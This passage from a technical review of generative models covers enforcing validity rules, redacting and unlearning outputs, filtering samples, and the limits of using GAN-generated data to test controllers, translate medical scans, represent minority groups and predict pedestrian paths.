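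With the layer, the violation rate was zero for every model and dataset, including the Wasserstein GAN, which had broken a rule in 98.2% of its medical rows without it. Developers can add the layer to a finished model, but training with it gives more realistic data. Classifiers used to distinguish the Wasserstein GAN's rows from real ones had an average F1 score of 0.945 without the layer, 0.930 with it added after training and 0.915 with it present during training.

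#### Disconnected regions

Many rules have alternatives or conditions, such as a minimum price that depends on the postcode. In 2025, Stoian and Giunchiglia extended the layer to handle any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The valid values of a column may then form several intervals, and the layer moves an invalid value to the nearest valid value. For example, if a value must lie between 1 and 2 or between 5 and 6, the layer changes 3 to 2 and 4 to 5.

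This layer also avoids a problem with continuous generators, which have to produce some samples in the gap between separate modes, because the layer's output jumps across that gap.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only rules that developers can write in this form, which excludes a limit on the product of two columns or a ban on violent photographs. The guarantee also depends on correct code. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) reports a bug in the released version of the 2024 layer, so developers should check the output with a separate program.

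#### Valid rows that are not realistic

Upreti and Belle show that a constraint layer can produce valid but unrealistic data. One of their datasets lists two energies for each molecule, the second always slightly larger than the first. The difference is about 100,000 times smaller than the energies, so a discriminator given the energies can't detect it. An ordinary generator puts the two in the wrong order about half the time. When the constraint layer was used during training, nothing pushed the generator to learn the difference, and the layer moved almost every row to the boundary, where the two energies are practically equal.

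An evaluation of the constraint layer used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the differences within real rows with those within generated rows. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On four datasets where such differences are small, the constraint layer's distance was between 0.57 and 1.00. On two of them, its Coverage, the nearest-neighbour score, was 0.05. Checking each column separately did not reveal the problem.

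Their alternative generates the first energy and a positive increment, then adds them to get the second:

second = first + log(1 + eᶻ),

where z can be any number. The order is then always correct, and the discriminator sees z directly. This lowered the distance to between 0.04 and 0.10 and raised Coverage from 0.05 to 0.20 on one dataset and 0.70 on another.

The increment is never exactly zero, so this method cannot reproduce ties, such as equal highest and lowest blood readings. On the medical data, using increments for every rule gave a distance of 0.319, compared with 0.140 for the constraint layer and 0.133 for a hybrid that chooses the method for each column. The hybrid matched or outperformed the constraint layer on all six of Stoian and colleagues' datasets.

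### Editing a finished generator

Developers may discover only after training that a model produces prohibited outputs. Privacy laws have encouraged research on data deletion, also called machine unlearning, which tries to produce the model that would have resulted from training without certain records. Kong and Chaudhuri distinguish deletion from data redaction, which aims to stop a model from producing certain outputs whether or not they were in the training data.

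Their redaction method continues the training of a finished GAN with a changed discriminator task. The real examples are the permitted training images, and the fake ones are a mixture of generated samples and prohibited images. They prove that the ideal result is the data distribution with the prohibited part removed. The prohibited images can come from three sources: a fixed collection, a validity oracle, or a classifier whose gradients also guide the training. With an oracle, the method works in rounds:

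1. Draw a batch of samples from the current generator.
2. Ask the oracle about each one, and add the invalid samples to the collection of prohibited images.
3. Train both networks on the updated collection, then repeat.

This is a simplified form of Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm. It concentrates on the violations the generator actually makes, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

Kong and Chaudhuri tested the method on generators trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They tried to remove one class from each generator, either the digit 0 or aeroplanes. The table gives the percentage of 50,000 samples that still belonged to that class.

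| Dataset | Extra epochs | Before | Fixed collection | Oracle | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 11 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 6.2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

To compare redaction with retraining, researchers deleted the CIFAR-10 training images that correlated with a class and retrained the GAN from scratch. Aeroplanes still made up 6.2% of its output, and deer made up 10.1%, which is about the share of deer in the original data. The classifier may have mislabelled some ambiguous images, but redaction gave lower rates for the same classes.

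Deleting training data has no effect on unwanted outputs that were never in it. Some generated CIFAR-10 samples were ambiguous, meaning they looked like a mixture of several objects, although no training image was ambiguous by the same definition. Redaction reduced the share of ambiguous samples from 2.28% to 1.67%, so such faults can be much harder to remove than a whole class.

Redaction can also disturb the permitted modes. Latent inputs that had produced the prohibited class gradually began producing similar-looking images of other classes, so those classes may gain most of the freed probability instead of it being spread proportionally across all the permitted classes. Giving the prohibited images more weight lowered the violation rate but worsened image quality. The tests did not measure coverage separately.

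A generator that learns from a classifier may also learn to produce images that fool it. Kong and Chaudhuri note that a variant of their method could be used to produce such images deliberately. Developers should therefore test the generator with a different classifier.

#### Prompts

*Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a method for models that take prompts, which edits only the part of the network that processes the prompt. The method trains this part to treat a prohibited prompt like a harmless one and to leave other prompts unchanged. Kong and Chaudhuri used it to remove the phrase "white belly" from a GAN that draws birds from descriptions. The edit took about half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with more than a day for the original training. The method does not stop a harmless prompt from occasionally producing a violent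 image.

#### Removing features and faces

Other methods target a feature or a person instead of a class. *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (Moon, Cho and Kim, 2023) collects generated images that have an unwanted feature, such as a hairstyle, then finds the feature's latent representation and uses it to retrain the generator without the feature. *Adapt then Unlearn* (2023) also begins with samples that a user has marked as unwanted. It first trains a copy of the generator to produce them, which locates the unwanted feature in weight space. It then trains the original generator on the acceptable samples, with a penalty for approaching the copy's weights.

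### Testing whether removed outputs return

A low violation rate after editing does not show that the information has gone. Several tests look for it in different ways:

- **The same latent inputs.** *SUGAR* (2025), which removes many people's faces from a GAN, generates a face from the same latent code before and after the edit and compares the two with a face-recognition network.
- **Other photographs of the same person.** *LEGATO* (2026) edits a face GAN using one photograph and then tests it with different ones. A method that had blocked only the original photograph would fail here.
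- **Attacks.** Moon and colleagues report that their edited models were more robust to an adversarial attack. A latent search with a detector, as described for measuring violations, serves the same purpose.
- **Relearning.** The tester trains the edited model on the removed material again and measures how quickly it returns. If it returns faster than in a model that never saw the material, the edited weights still contain information about it.

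In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran the relearning test on variational autoencoders and diffusion transformers. On handwritten digits, the edited model relearned the removed class more slowly than a model retrained without it, but on faces it relearned the removed data faster, so its weights still encoded the removed data. Success on a simple dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a harder one.

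Removed outputs can also return by accident. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) cites work in which diffusion models regained removed concepts after further training on unrelated prompts, so developers should repeat the tests after every update. If they publish the weights, anyone can do this training.

Suppressing copies of private data is not enough, because a membership test may still reveal that the data was used in training. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a test that uses a likelihood ratio to check whether a GAN has deleted given data.

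### Filtering the samples

The last option is to leave the generator unchanged and filter out prohibited samples. If the filter makes no errors, none of the accepted samples are prohibited and the permitted modes keep their relative proportions, but filtering cannot add a mode that the generator never produces.

Rejection sampling takes an average of 1/(1 − r) draws per accepted sample, where r is the violation rate. That is 1.01 draws at a rate of 1%, and 1/0.018, or about 56, at the 98.2% rate of the Wasserstein GAN on the medical data. Stoian and Giunchiglia consider rejection infeasible at high violation rates, although 56 draws may be acceptable when the generator is fast and a program can check each row.

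Most filters make mistakes. If a filter catches a share s of violations and wrongly rejects a share f of valid samples, the violation rate among accepted samples is

r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − f)].

With r = 1%, s = 99% and f = 5%, the violation rate among accepted outputs is 0.0001/0.9406, or about 0.011%. Ten million accepted outputs would still contain about 1,060 violations. The same filter applied to the Wasserstein GAN's medical rows would leave a violation rate of 36%, because so few of those rows are valid. The violation rate after filtering therefore depends on the generator's own violation rate as well as the filter's error rates.

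The 5% of valid samples that the filter rejects may be concentrated in a few modes. If they all come from one mode that makes up 5% of the permitted output, the filter removes that mode entirely. Developers should therefore measure coverage both before and after filtering.

#### Rejection with the discriminator

A GAN's own discriminator can also serve as a filter. Tanielian and colleagues describe a method, introduced by Azadi and colleagues in 2019, that needs a discriminator trained to classify images as real or generated. For an ideal one, D/(1 − D) equals p/q. The sampler accepts an output with probability

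(p(x)/q(x)) / M,

where M is the largest value of the ratio. The density of accepted samples is then proportional to q(x) · p(x)/q(x), which is p(x), so the accepted samples follow the data distribution wherever the generator can reach it.

The leaky generator in the earlier example puts a quarter of its output where there is no data, so the ratio is 4/3 for valid outputs and 0 for the others. The sampler accepts every valid output and rejects the rest. If the generator produces a mode too rarely, the sampler has to reject valid outputs too. For a mode at a tenth of its proper frequency, the ratio is 10, so the sampler has to reject about nine in ten ordinary images to restore the balance. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) deals with the case where the number of draws is limited.

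This filter does not remove prohibited material found in the training data. If the generator produces such material less often than it appears in the data, the filter makes it more common. Real discriminators also only approximate the ratio, and a Wasserstein critic does not estimate it. Tanielian and colleagues' method rejects samples from the parts of the latent space where the generator's output changes fastest, so it needs no discriminator and works on any trained generator.

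#### Who controls the filter

Kong and Chaudhuri note that a developer who gives a model to others cannot make them filter its outputs. This is a reason to change the training data or weights if the model will be public. When users can reach the model only through a service, the developer can filter every output and update the filter without retraining.

### Which method suits which output

Developers can combine these methods, for example by filtering the data, training with negative examples and checking the final samples. The relevant violation rate is then the rate after the last step.

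| Prohibited output | Methods that can address it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broken linear rules in a table | Constraint layer, generated increments, rejection by a program | A constraint layer can distort the data near the boundary, and rejection is slow at high violation rates |
| Other invalid outputs that are absent from the data | Negative data augmentation, redaction with an oracle, rejection with the discriminator or an oracle | Only rejection with a perfect oracle guarantees a rate of zero |
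| Unwanted material in the training data | Data filtering, Rumi-GAN, redaction, output filter | Detectors miss some examples, and later training can restore what an edit removed |
| Prohibited combinations of permitted features | Negative examples of the combination, redaction with an oracle, output filter | Developers or their oracle must recognise the combination as prohibited |
| Copies of private records | Differential privacy, deletion and retraining, rejection of outputs too close to a training record | Differential privacy can reduce coverage of rare cases, and rejection does not prevent membership tests |

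## Using GAN samples where a missed case can cause harm

Generated images are an easy way to test a controller, such as a network that steers a vehicle, but passing the test is weak evidence of safety if the generator never produces the conditions in which the controller fails.

### What a clean test on generated cases proves

Let a case be everything the controller sees in one run, and let F be the set of cases in which it fails. The real failure rate is p(F), and the rate in generated tests is q(F). The two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance TV(p, q), so

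p(F) = q(F) + [p(F) − q(F)] ≤ q(F) + TV(p, q).

Suppose a generator misses 2% of real conditions and reproduces the rest in the right proportions. The real and generated distributions differ most on the missing conditions, which have probability 0.02 in reality and 0 in the tests, so the distance is 0.02. Even if the controller never fails on a generated case, its real failure rate could be as high as 2%, because it might fail in all the missing conditions. The tests alone therefore cannot show that the rate is below 2%.

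Running more generated tests barely lowers the bound on the real failure rate. After n tests without a failure, q(F) is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the bound is 2% + 3/n, which is 2.03% after 10,000 tests and still just over 2% after ten million. The missing cases may also be the dangerous ones, because generators tend to drop rare cases, and generators with limited steepness produce extreme values too rarely.

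Real-world tests help if the developers know which conditions are missing. If the missing 2% is heavy rain, 300 real runs in heavy rain without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate there. Heavy rain then adds at most about 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

The distance has to cover whole runs, because small gaps per image can add up over a run. If a run uses 16 images and each has an independent 2% chance of being a kind the generator misses, about 28% of runs include at least one such image.

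*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves a bound of the same form for robots, with an allowance α for the gap between simulation and reality. Such bounds tend to be loose. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) calculates upper bounds on failure rates from simulations and measurements, and says that they are larger than safety applications typically require.

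### Verifying a controller on generated images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. They wanted to prove that it would work for every image it might receive, but nobody can list all the 8-by-16-pixel images that look like a runway. So they trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers, into an image. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

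The proof works as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification program to bound the steering angles that any generated image could cause.
3. Work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large range of starting positions and guides it close to the centre within 16 seconds. Because the proof covers every image the generator can produce, q(F) is exactly zero for those starting positions, but the proof does not extend to any other images.

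Mode collapse nearly undermined this approach. The verification program needed a simpler generator than the original GAN's, so Katz and colleagues trained two small replacements. The one they trained adversarially seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered views that include a dash. The other, trained mainly to copy the original generator's images, did produce views with dashes, and they used it for the proof.

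A search for the closest image that each generator could make to every training image revealed the collapse. The collapsed generator's closest images were farther from the training images, and its worst match lacked large parts of a dash. This check cannot reveal conditions that are absent from the training data, which came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

The bound is useless when it is computed from pixels. A generator with four inputs almost never reproduces a real 128-pixel image exactly, so the total variation distance between real and generated images is close to 1. The images affect failures only through the controller's actions, so developers can compare those actions instead.

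*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a car has to climb a hill. Replacing a GAN with a model trained by regression cut the image error by 95%, but the error in the controller's actions fell by only 20%, from 0.311 to 0.248. Adding the action error to the training loss reduced the action error to 0.018. A good check is therefore to run the controller on real and generated images of the same situation and compare its actions.

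Regression with squared error is a simple form of maximum likelihood, so these results suggest that likelihood training can help but is not enough. Geng and colleagues' model also produces only one image per situation, so it cannot represent changes in lighting.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, include such changes through latent inputs that represent physical quantities. This lets developers say which conditions a proof covers. On the taxiing images, their regression model scored 0.904 in structural similarity to real frames, against 0.849 for a GAN of the same size. The comparison favours their model because its training loss included structural similarity. They also state that no formal guarantee links their model to a real camera. GANs are still used for this purpose, for example in *Learning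 Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025).

#### Video world models

Robot developers now also test controllers in world models, which generate the video a robot would see after each action. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, using 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a robot's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The study tested complete systems, so it does not show whether the training objective caused these errors.

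In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates for six robot controllers had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. Even a correlation this high does not show that the predicted rates are correct, because a simulator that halved every failure rate would have a correlation of 1.

Generated tests are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes potentially unsafe behaviour that researchers found in generated video and then reproduced with real robots. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards plausible failures because ordinary generation often misses them. Developers can also measure how well a model covers the failures, as *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does for simulated collisions.

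### Tumours that appear or disappear in translated scans

Medical image translation turns one kind of scan into another. The result can look entirely real and still be wrong for the patient.

CycleGAN, a common translation method, does not need pairs of scans from the same patient. Its discriminator compares translated images with real images of the target kind, and a second generator must recover the original scan from the translation. Suppose half the original scans show tumours but only 10% of the target images do. If the generator translates the scans correctly, the ideal discriminator gives tumour images a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and healthy images a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The generator can therefore raise its score by erasing tumours, and it matches the target distribution if it erases four out of five. The recovery requirement does not reliably prevent this, because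 the translated image can contain hidden information that lets the second generator restore the tumour.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this on two types of brain MRI, Flair and T1. They used 1,400 image slices for training and 300 for testing. They compared three methods at 11 levels of tumour prevalence, from 0% to 100% of the target images, which gave 33 models. They then used a classifier to detect tumours in the translated test images.

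- **CycleGAN** changed the diagnosis most. The more tumours the target images contained, the more the classifier found in the translations. A model whose target images were all healthy removed tumours, and one whose target images all had tumours added them.
- **A conditional GAN**, which learned from paired scans, gave more stable diagnoses, but its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours.
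- **Regression on paired scans**, which minimised the absolute error of each pixel, was the least biased. It failed when the training data contained no tumours at all.

Minimising absolute error is equivalent to maximum likelihood training if the pixel errors follow a Laplace distribution of fixed width. A likelihood-trained model therefore avoided most of the problem, but not for a disease missing from its training data. The fairest comparison is with the conditional GAN, because CycleGAN was not trained on paired scans. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because the scans were synthetic and the classifier was only 80% accurate.

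A score such as FID, which compares whole sets of images, may not detect these errors. If a model erases tumours from ten patients' scans and adds tumours to the scans of ten others, the share of scans with tumours stays the same. To measure the errors, developers need patients who have had both kinds of scan, and separate counts of erased and added tumours. To show with 95% confidence that a model erases fewer than 1% of tumours, they would need to test it on about 300 patients with tumours and find no erasures.

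Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated images without tools to verify them. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) still lists invented and missing features as a critical risk and calls for standard ways to measure them. *MRI-to-CT synthesis using drifting models* (2026) notes that diffusion models often reduce some failures specific to GANs, but this general remark does not measure how many diagnoses were altered.

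### Minority groups in synthetic training data

Cohen and colleagues did not object to using translated images as extra training data. But if the generator makes too few examples of a minority group, a model trained on its output has less chance to learn about that group.

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained several GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities. People labelled 50 of the original faces and 150 from each of two GANs, DCGAN and the more advanced ProGAN. They judged 24% of the original faces to be non-white, compared with 1.33% of DCGAN's and 11.33% of ProGAN's. The share judged to have mostly feminine features fell from 20% in the original faces to 6.67% in DCGAN's. In a set of 10,000 synthetic faces with DCGAN's proportions, 133 would be non-white, compared with 2,400 at the original proportions.

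The original figure of 24% comes from 50 faces, so the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 38%. Even so, DCGAN's loss is clear, but ProGAN's is less certain. A commercial classifier applied to 5,000 images from each source showed a smaller effect on gender. It labelled 16.5% of the original faces as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's and 14.8% of ProGAN's. Jain and colleagues report a p-value of 0.09 for ProGAN's drop, so it may be due to chance. AdaGAN, designed to reduce mode dropping, did worst at 3.9%, although the classifier could not label 11.8% of its faces. Jain and colleagues did not train another model on the synthetic faces, so they did not measure harm to such a model's users.

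Counting each group in the real and generated images, using the same labelling method for both, shows whether the GAN has lost a group. Average scores are not enough because they barely change when the lost group is small.

Likelihood training helps only under some conditions. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained BigGAN and diffusion models of several sizes on celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, then compared how often each attribute appeared in real and generated images. BigGAN changed these frequencies considerably more than a large diffusion model with a similar overall quality score. But a smaller diffusion model changed them about as much as BigGAN did, so model size mattered as well as the training method.

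The large diffusion model's average change was as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes with a fairly clear boundary, such as eyeglasses, but at least 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree, such as a pointy nose. Part of the larger change comes from the classifier, because many faces lie close to its dividing line and a slight change in appearance can switch their label. Even a drop of 0.71 points could cause harm, since it would remove most of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

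### Pedestrian paths that nobody would take

A self-driving vehicle has to predict where pedestrians will walk. A pedestrian approaching a junction might turn left or right, and each choice is a separate mode. A continuous generator that covers both modes also has to produce some paths in between, and the vehicle might brake suddenly for one of these even though no pedestrian would take it. If the generator drops a mode instead, the vehicle might not brake when it should.

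Dendorfer, Elflein and Leal-Taixé (2021), in *MG-GAN*, use several generators to address this. A separate network takes the scene as input and estimates how likely each generator is to suit it. They tested the method on simulated street scenes in which people had drawn several plausible continuations for each pedestrian. The table gives the precision and recall of the predicted paths. The error is the average distance from the true path to the closest of 20 predictions.

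| Model | Error (pixels) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with one generator | 28.81 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| PECNet | 13.14 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Trajectron++ (variational autoencoder) | 13.15 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| MG-GAN | 22.09 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The usual error measure would have hidden the problem because it considers only the best prediction. A model that made one perfect prediction and 19 impossible ones would have an error of zero. Trajectron++ had less than half the error of the single-generator GAN, but at its precision, about 12 of every 20 predicted paths would be unrealistic. Measuring precision reveals this, but it requires several acceptable paths for each scene, and most recordings of real pedestrians contain only the path the person took.

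Likelihood training did not solve the problem either. Trajectron++, the variational autoencoder, had the best recall but the worst precision. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that Trajectron++'s training objective caused its low precision.

In a separate test on artificial scenes, a single generator had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.48. Adding more generators alone raised recall to 0.68 but lowered precision to 0.37. With the selection network and a classifier that pushes the generators towards different paths, precision reached 0.77 and recall 0.95.

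At MG-GAN's precision on the street scenes, about six in every 20 paths would be unrealistic. Dendorfer and colleagues argue that such predictions could endanger other road users, but they did not test them in a vehicle. A simple rule can exclude paths through walls, but it may not exclude an unrealistic path that crosses open ground between two plausible directions.

Newer predictors often use flow matching. *TrajFlow* (2025) gradually turns Gaussian noise into possible future paths, and *MoFlow* (2025) compresses a similar process into one step. If the flow has limited steepness, the connectedness argument applies to these models too, so developers should measure their precision as well as their best-of-20 error.
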